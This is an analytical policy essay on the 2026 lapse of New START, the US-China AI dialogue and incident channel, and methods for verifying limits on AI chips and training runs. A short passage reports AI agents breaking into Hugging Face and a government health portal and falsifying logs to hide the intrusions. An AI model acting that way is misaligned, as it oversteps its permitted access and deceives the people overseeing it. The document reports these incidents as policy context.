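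New START expired on 5 February 2026. American and Russian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi that week, and the Kremlin said both saw a need for new talks soon. The two countries also agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces. Later that month an American delegation met Russian and then Chinese officials in Geneva. China's ambassador there, Shen Jian, said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect his country to join three-way negotiations (TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*). Russia wanted any new treaty to take account of British and French weapons. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue with Washington and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)).

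Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first joint meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The other promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It sets no date for the dialogue and mentions no limits or verification.

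The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement at the summit left out China's long-standing condition that it will not join arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. He may have been preparing to drop the condition. But leaving it out of one statement commits him to little, and Trump said on the same day that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. If Trump described the exchange accurately, the obstacle is more a disagreement about terms than a misunderstanding. The United States has thousands of warheads and China has hundreds, so an equal freeze on new weapons would preserve the American lead, as Stassen's proposed freeze would have done in 1955.

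Suspicion adds to the difficulty. The United States accuses China of secret nuclear tests, and officials from the two countries have met quietly this year to discuss the charge. China broke off earlier nuclear talks after a single meeting in November 2023, in protest at American arms transfers to Taiwan. Daryl Kimball, a long-standing advocate of disarmament, complained in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations in any format. He added that the five recognised nuclear powers' formal dialogue, under way since 2010, had produced no tangible results on arms control.

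### Two readings of the record

One reading is that arms control never changes what an adversary wants. The strategist Colin Gray, whom opponents of SALT II liked to quote, later called it a paradox that the states that most need an agreement are too hostile to keep one, which leaves agreements to states friendly enough not to need them. Russia's 9M729 missile is the best evidence for this view. The Obama administration was complaining about the missile in 2013, before the seizure of Crimea, Western sanctions or the full-scale war, so those events cannot have caused the violation. Russia had accepted inspections for thirteen years, but this cooperation did not stop it from building the missile it wanted after the inspections ended.

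The other reading is that verification worked until worsening relations between the two countries ended it. This explains New START much better. For nine years, inspectors made nearly all the visits the treaty allowed. Inspections stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the war in Ukraine and Putin's refusal to admit American inspectors while the United States was helping to arm Ukraine kept them from resuming. The United States had found no large breach of the limits. If Russia had signed only to cheat, it is hard to see why it first allowed about 164 inspections of its bases, or why it apparently stayed close to the limit for at least two years after inspections ended.

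Neither reading explains China's role well. The United States might have left the INF Treaty later, or tried harder to save it, if China had not been building missiles outside the treaty's limits. It might have accepted Putin's one-year offer if China's arsenal had stayed at 200 warheads. A better American opinion of Russia would not have removed either concern about China.

Gray's argument also sets a standard that New START did not need to meet. The treaty was meant to limit warheads and let each side count them, and for most of its life it did both without making Russia friendlier. Its weakness was that counting required Russia's consent. After Putin withdrew that consent, the United States could still see by satellite that nothing large had changed, but it could not tell whether Russia had 1,549 warheads or 1,560.

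## The AI race and talks between the United States and China

China has resisted joining nuclear arms control, but it has agreed to talk to the United States about artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November, according to American officials, their presidents agreed that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Throughout these months American officials described AI as a race that the United States had to win. The talks are therefore a messy test of whether such language keeps rivals from cooperating.

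### Who talks about a race

The main American text is *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. It describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan therefore calls for faster permits for data centres, less regulation, exports of American AI to allies, tighter enforcement of chip controls, and resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies. It also recommends testing advanced models for national security risks, so the administration did not treat speed and safety as complete opposites.

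Companies have used the race to argue for different policies. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the White House that America could lose if copyright law kept American developers from using data that Chinese developers used freely. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. Dario Amodei, who heads its competitor Anthropic, has cited the rivalry to argue for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, cited it to argue for looser controls, saying that Chinese customers who could not buy American chips would build their own.

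President Trump has used the same argument about data centres, which many voters opposed in the 2026 midterm elections. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he urged communities to accept them for a price, since "if it's not this country, there's somebody else outside". The argument can support both selling chips and withholding them, so it does not determine policy by itself and mostly makes whatever the speaker already wanted seem more important.

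Chinese officials talk less openly about winning. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and President Xi Jinping has told the Communist Party leadership that the country must become self-reliant in the technology. Abroad, the government talks about sharing it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. This language is also framing, because it presents the United States as a power that holds other countries back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made a more concrete complaint in 2024, when he told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

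### Whether race language weakens regulation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race, even if no race existed, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make it harder for governments to discuss shared risks. Critics have since added that governments use the race to excuse weak domestic rules and vague international ones. If all that matters is who wins, a safety test that delays a model by three months seems to help the rival.

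Plenty of evidence shows that people make this argument against regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing on winning the AI race, he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

It is harder to show that the argument changed what legislators did. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although supporters of the ban had said a patchwork of state rules would help China. California passed a safety law for the largest developers two months later. Regulation also costs AI companies money, so they would probably have opposed much of it even without a Chinese rival.

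International initiatives have produced little more than principles. The United States and China both signed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and in 2024 each supported the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. None of these texts limits what a state may build. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign even the general statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed.

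American objections extend beyond agreements with China. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, as saying that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20, which includes many of its allies, not to govern AI. A government that rejects binding rules even with its allies has some reason besides an enemy image. Many of these texts would also have stayed vague whatever language the governments used, because there is no accepted way to verify limits on AI.

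### Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. The delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and raised Chinese misuse of AI. Officials from both sides said the Chinese delegates brought up American restrictions on China's access to AI, chiefly the export controls on chips. A diplomat responsible for North American affairs led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting as part of its wider relations with Washington.

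An American could reasonably have concluded that China was using safety talks to get chips. But a Chinese official could point to a speech of September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls, in which Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Talks without chips would have omitted what the Chinese delegates saw as the main thing the United States was doing to China in AI. Some reactive devaluation is possible, since China had signed a statement on AI safety when Britain was the host. But the Geneva talks do not show it clearly, because Britain had not imposed the chip controls.

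In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, because the United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in such decisions, and there was no public sign that China planned to delegate them to AI. The statement also gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance, but it showed that the two leaders could agree publicly that a particular use of AI was too dangerous. Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, so Biden had little time to build on the agreement.

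### Mythos and the September summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted who could use it. American officials worried about the risk such a model posed to banks, and the Treasury began working with the eleven largest to fix their vulnerabilities. In May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the American and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected Google and OpenAI to make similar jumps in ability.

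Bessent also said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then roll them out to the world. He treated the American lead as a condition for talks, which is the reverse of the view that a contest for the lead prevents them. His remarks could also make a Chinese official wonder whether the guardrails were meant to keep China behind.

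The danger became less hypothetical over the summer. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites reports that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent could do this by accident, one could also break into a Chinese government system.

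Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, American negotiators proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides held their first dialogue on AI that month, under the mechanism they use for trade talks. It was the first only in that forum, because they had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier. The trade mechanism gave the AI discussion regular meetings and senior officials, but probably also exposed it to disputes over tariffs.

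After the summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gave the American account of the results. Trump had begun calling the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and according to the American text both sides would use that term, but the Chinese text still used "AI". The table compares the two governments' accounts of the September agreement and of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November.

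| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incidents (September) | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Human control (November) | Agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved | Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control |
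| Limits (November) | Agreement on "joint guardrails" | Xi's call for more communication and coordination on safety risks |

The two texts' accounts of the September agreement differ only in the name, which matters little to how a channel would operate. Neither defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

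### What happened in Shenzhen

The governments had promised to hold the dialogue's next exchange by November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Treasury's prepared text as reported in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

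Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour on 19 November, but it is doubtful that the dialogue itself held a session. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the American reports of what followed mention a session, the opening of the incident channel or any sharing of testing methods. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. The presidents' conversation may have served as the promised exchange.

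The most specific result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. According to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026), Trump had already told NBC that both men thought some minimal limits would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

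The Chinese text is more cautious. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries *should* strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It used "super intelligence" only when summarising Trump's remarks, and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. It reported that the presidents had agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it did not report an agreement on military AI or on guardrails. Such accounts are short and leave things out, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong. But anyone who later accused China of breaking the military understanding would have no published Chinese commitment to cite.

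Even on the American account, the terms are too loose to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do. An officer who approves a program's recommendation after two seconds is involved, but might add very little judgement.

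### What an incident channel can do

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that some people have likened the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline let leaders talk in a crisis, but it did not limit weapons or give either side a way to count the other's missiles. The AI channel would likewise leave both countries free to build and use any system they liked.

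A warning channel between the two governments could still prevent a serious mistake. If AI agents from an American company broke into the computers of a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack, and the American government might not know what had happened either. The experts VOA interviewed suggested several events that might require a warning, including an agent getting into systems in either country without permission and an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for warnings and have technical staff to handle them.

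Bayes' rule shows why the content of a message matters. Suppose that Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. An innocent government would say this with probability 0.95, but a guilty one would do so with probability 0.9, so the chance of a deliberate attack falls only to about 49%. Now suppose that Washington calls before the Chinese have noticed anything, lists the affected systems and shuts the agents down. If an innocent government would do this with probability 0.6 and an attacker with probability 0.1, the chance falls to

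(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a channel needs to carry evidence as well as assurances. This creates a smaller version of the trade-off between transparency and security, because technical details that clear a government of an attack may also reveal what its models can do or where its defences are weak. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. The Hugging Face incident raises another difficulty. If agents falsify their logs, even an honest government may send false evidence.

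A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. But a warning system can keep working after relations worsen, as the United States and Russia showed when they kept notifying each other of missile launches after New START's inspections ended.

### Reasons for distrust

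The United States and China each believe, correctly, that the other wants to get ahead in AI. American officials say openly that they want to keep their lead, and China has published its plan for 2030. It is uncertain how each would use an advantage, and whether it would keep a promise that hurt its interests.

Chinese officials have recent reasons to doubt American promises. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April and allowed them again in July. In his first term, he had taken the United States out of the Iran nuclear agreement and the INF Treaty. The friendlier relationship of 2026 also appears to rest on two people. Bessent said in New York that the relationship between the two presidents now defined relations between their countries, and Trump, who cannot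 be president after January 2029, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be trouble while the two of them held power, according to The Straits Times.

Beijing also has reason to judge Washington by its chip rules. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations could rent in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. It also quotes Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, who took Trump's remarks as a sign that his party's midterm losses had not changed his approach to China. A state newspaper's decision to print this view suggests that some people in China had worried the losses would change it.

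American officials have their own complaints. Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. American authorities also suspect smugglers of sending restricted chips to China.

### A real conflict of interest

The argument against blaming language is that the two governments want incompatible things. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued after the September summit that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

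A simple calculation shows how this could block a limit even if neither side misperceives the other's motives. Suppose the two countries are dividing 100 units of future advantage, and freezing AI at its present level would give 70 to the United States and 30 to China. If they race and China catches up, each gets 50. If China fails, the United States gets 90 and China gets 10. The Chinese government thinks China has a 60% chance of catching up, but the American government thinks the chance is only 40%.

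| | Freeze | Race | Race with accidents that cost each side 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 74 | 69 |
| China | 30 | 34 | 29 |

Both sides prefer the race over the freeze because each expects to do well in it. Dividing the 100 units differently would not help, because together they expect 108 from racing. The United States and China seem to have a similar disagreement, and polite language would not change either side's estimate. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, while according to McGuire, Chinese leaders think they can close the gap.

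In the last column, both governments have come to believe that racing would cause accidents that leave each of them 5 units worse off. Both then prefer the freeze, although they still disagree about who is winning and think no better of each other. The example assumes that both would keep the agreement. If either suspected the other of cheating, it would value the freeze less, and the enemy image would begin to matter again.

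The incident channel avoids this conflict because neither government gains if a runaway program starts a war, and each can warn the other without giving up its place in the race. Agreement on the channel is therefore weak evidence that the two could agree on a limit. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. That confidence would probably also make him less willing to stop racing.

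### What changed before the talks advanced

Race language does not appear to be the main obstacle to the talks. Biden's officials, who usually spoke of managing competition responsibly, got one meeting and the sentence on nuclear weapons. Trump has said that the main thing in AI is beating China, yet his officials got a dialogue and a promised channel. Reagan's record also shows that hostile language need not prevent a later treaty.

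Officials softened their language in November. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), Bessent promised to "de-risk, not to decouple" and said that seeking a more balanced relationship "does not reflect hostility", and the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that both countries would gain from cooperation. But they were speaking mostly about trade. The new tone may have helped the Shenzhen meeting go smoothly, but the governments had agreed on the AI dialogue in September, six weeks before the speeches, so it cannot explain that agreement.

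The perceived danger fits the timing better. The talks about guardrails followed Mythos, and the American proposal for alerts followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The proposal's content fits too, because a government that had just seen agents get out of control would want a channel for incidents. In September Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead. By 20 November he was announcing joint guardrails and joking that super intelligence might be "too super". Between those dates, growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

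Trade most likely brought the leaders together, and the events of 2026 gave them a reason to discuss AI once they were there. In the autumn of 2025, months before Mythos, Trump had accepted an invitation to Beijing. Both leaders wanted to preserve a trade truce that runs out on 10 January 2027, and after the midterms Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers. A modest agreement on AI also gave each of them something to announce. These interests alone would not have put AI incidents on the agenda, but without them the fear of such incidents might have produced only another meeting like the one in Geneva.

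That judgement rests almost entirely on public statements. Declassified records showed that American officials in 1955 privately doubted the disarmament they were proposing, but no declassified records exist for 2026. The evidence about China is especially limited. Xi's call for human control over AI resembles what his government had been saying since 2023, so it is hard to tell whether Mythos changed his views or only those of the US government.

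The talks also have not tested whether race language would obstruct a binding limit, because neither government has publicly proposed one that the other could check. Such a proposal would require an American president to explain why a country that must win should agree to slow down. The survey experiment on a withdrawal in the Arctic suggests that Trump might manage this more easily than a president with a reputation as a dove. He would still have to offer more than a presidential understanding to senators who expect China to cheat.

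## Verifying an AI agreement between rivals

Researchers have spent several years working out how rivals could verify a limit on AI. Most of their proposals rely on counting and monitoring computer chips, much as SALT relied on counting missile silos. Chips are easier to hide than silos, so how much inspection a government demands will depend heavily on how many chips it thinks its rival has hidden.

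### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could cap the size of training runs, the long computations in which developers build AI models from data. It could also limit or register each country's stock of AI chips, or forbid certain uses of AI, such as letting a program decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

Limits on use would be the hardest to verify, because a state can change its software quickly and would rarely show a rival its military procedures. INF Treaty inspectors had detectors that could tell one type of missile from another by the neutrons it gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable test that can detect harm before it happens. Some researchers are trying to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would all accept.

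Training runs are easier to define, because developers can measure them by the number of arithmetic operations they take. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny. The number is only a rough guide to danger, since developers can improve a model after its main training run or run many copies of it at once.

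### The main checks

Chip accounting would start at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Inspectors could therefore register each new chip and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for new chips, but they leave aside whether governments would agree to it.

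Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Random checks can't reveal unregistered chips, but they work well for registered ones. If a country had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips, inspectors who looked for 230 chips picked at random from the register would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

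Data-centre inspection is the simplest check. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and return to see whether anything has moved. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that governments could begin such visits immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. They also argued that more access can often make up for missing technology. Rivals that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusion than rivals that could wait for better technology.

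With on-chip reporting, the chip itself supplies the evidence. It could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a coded question from a trusted server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip moved from Singapore to Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 25 milliseconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers this method non-invasive and possible with existing technology, though export officials do not yet use it. Its weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai.

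Chips could also record how much computation they have done, which would show whether a data centre had enough unexplained time for a forbidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted twenty mechanisms by readiness and found that such meters were still in research and development.

The most ambitious proposals would prove facts about a computation without revealing its content. In one design, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each, which commits the developer to the copy's contents without disclosing them. The verifier later picks an interval at random, and a secure computer repeats that part of the training to check whether the result matches the next fingerprint. A false training history invented afterwards would not match the fingerprints. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts these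 proofs of training at the research stage too. They also need a computer that both governments trust not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

Imperfect checks can catch more violations together than alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on chips, checks outside them and checks that rely on people, including network taps, electrical sensors and whistleblower programmes. If three such checks each independently caught half of all violations, together they would catch about 88%. They would catch fewer if one trick could defeat all three.

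### How many hidden chips

A worked example shows why the number of hidden chips matters. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, might average 40% of that in practice. The run would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 289 days on 10,000.

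Suppose also that the other government needs 20 days' warning before the run finishes, to protest or to restart its own programme. The table shows how often inspectors would have to visit each suspect building, assuming they always recognise a hidden data centre when they visit one.

| Hidden chips | Days to finish the run | Longest gap between visits | Visits per building each year |
|---|---|---|---|
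| 10,000 | 289 | 269 days | 1 or 2 |
| 30,000 | 96 | 76 days | about 5 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 9 days | about 40 |
| 150,000 | 19 | none | inspectors must stay |

A government that fears 10,000 hidden chips can accept a treaty with occasional visits. One that fears 100,000 will demand almost constant access, and with 150,000 hidden chips even a permanent inspector could not give 20 days' warning. Two governments could reasonably disagree about how many chips are hidden. Epoch could not trace about 1.12 million of the chips it attributed to China to a particular owner. If China had hidden 1% of those, the run would take about 258 days, compared with 26 days if it had hidden 10%. An enemy image could make the 10% figure seem obvious without any new evidence.

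Satellites would reduce the number of buildings to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A single site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would be much easier, and could do the same work if the developer could train one model across all of them. Long-distance links might reduce efficiency, but even if it fell from 40% to 20%, the run would take only 58 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres.

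Better training methods will make the problem worse. If developers learned to produce an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 chips could train it in 29 days instead of 289. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as training needs less computation, finding hidden chips will become impractical sooner than tracking new chips or watching known ones. They favour finding existing chips when an agreement begins, because new chips would then come mainly from the factories.

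### What inspectors could learn

Frequent visits bring back the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Unlike a missile, a model could be stolen during a visit by an inspector who copied its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Even without touching a computer, inspectors might learn how a company arranges its chips or protects its network. A data centre might also run intelligence or military programs unrelated to the treaty.

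How serious this is depends partly on how easily inspectors can tell civilian from military uses and on how much else they would see. Warships look different from merchant ships, so the naval powers could limit their warships between the world wars without inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's armed forces and industry, and many governments have accepted inspectors in them.

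Anti-satellite weapons were a harder case. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them and failed, although they signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in those years. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, so watching from the ground would not reveal its purpose. An inspector who looked inside might have learned about military reconnaissance and navigation systems.

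For arms control, AI seems more like satellites than uranium. The same chip can serve a chatbot, a hospital or a military planner, and armed forces and businesses increasingly rely on such chips. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was civilian or military. But they would still have to enter buildings where other sensitive work was going on.

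Some checks would reveal less. Scher and Thiergart describe connecting 128 chips closely while allowing very little data in or out of the group. The group could answer users' questions but could not usefully share a training run with other groups. On the assumptions in the example above, one group working alone would need about 62 years for 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they would not need to see the models or the code. The method suits data centres that only run finished models, because a company could not use its chips for large training runs while the restriction was in place.

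### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

A device that one government regards as a monitor can look like a weapon to another. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. They wanted to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could resume sales of its H20 chip in China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that, according to American experts, the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

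The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, and a proposal to put tracking in future chips doesn't show that the H20 already had it. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a commercial reason to cast doubt on American ones. Nvidia had a large market to protect. But the suspicion had some basis, since American politicians were openly discussing such devices as a way to enforce controls on China.

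The difficulty would remain even if everyone accepted Nvidia's denial. The owner of a chip that reports its location has to trust that the reporting system does nothing else, and that its maker can't later change what it does. Some proposed treaties go further than reporting. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows for devices that let an international council disable chips remotely if it can't verify compliance. A state that trusted the council might see this as a sensible precaution, but one that expected a war would worry that an enemy could take control of the devices and turn off its AI systems on the first day of fighting.

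*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that export controls offer a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use. That is true of the engineering, but the H20 dispute suggests that such tests may do political harm. If Chinese officials first encounter location checks as something Washington imposes on China alone, they may think less of the same checks in a treaty. This would be a form of reactive devaluation, though with better grounds than usual. Beijing would have less reason to object if the checks applied to both countries' chips and used a design that both could examine.

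### Why an agreement might not last

An agreement that works when governments sign it may become harder to verify later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The leader begins six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up, because it had made most of its earlier progress by learning from the leader and would have less to learn as the gap closed. If it waited two years before breaking the agreement, the leader would appear six months ahead throughout the pause, but the follower's larger stock of chips would then let it catch up in 5.7 months.

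In the model, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a race at 1, and a secret advance that the other fails to answer at 3.2. A country that is caught in time ends up in a race. If monitors catch a cheater with probability p, cheating does not pay as long as

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32%. This is a low requirement, but the monitors have less time to meet it as the pause goes on. They need more inspectors or better instruments to have the same chance of finding a violation in six months as in twelve. The two countries will pay for this only while it costs less than the 1.5 that each gains by avoiding a race.

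| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from avoiding a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

On these figures, the agreement is worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the countries also agree to match each other's safety research and verify that they do, the pause becomes safer and the agreement stays worthwhile for 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

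The dates mean little because Gan chose the values for illustration. The model also treats overtaking the leader's frozen position as decisive, although in Gan's scenario a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the most advanced kind of AI first. The model includes the resources needed for monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which would make an agreement harder to sustain. The time needed to catch up falls because both countries keep adding chips. A treaty that also limited chip production could slow that decline, but it would restrict the economy much more broadly.

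Gan's more general point, that a lead which looks stable can leave less and less time to respond, is persuasive. The model can also show how an enemy image might prevent an agreement. Suppose the leader believes that its rival values an unanswered advance at 4 instead of 3.2. It will then want a 50% chance of catching a violation instead of 32%. On the first day, enough monitoring would cost 1.56, which is more than the 1.5 either country would gain, so there would be no agreement even if the belief was wrong.

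An agreement is also harder to sustain when the rivals are more evenly matched. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader but with as many chips could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original price of monitoring, the two could not sustain a pause. So it matters whether China is years behind in chips, as Bessent claimed, or close to catching up.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

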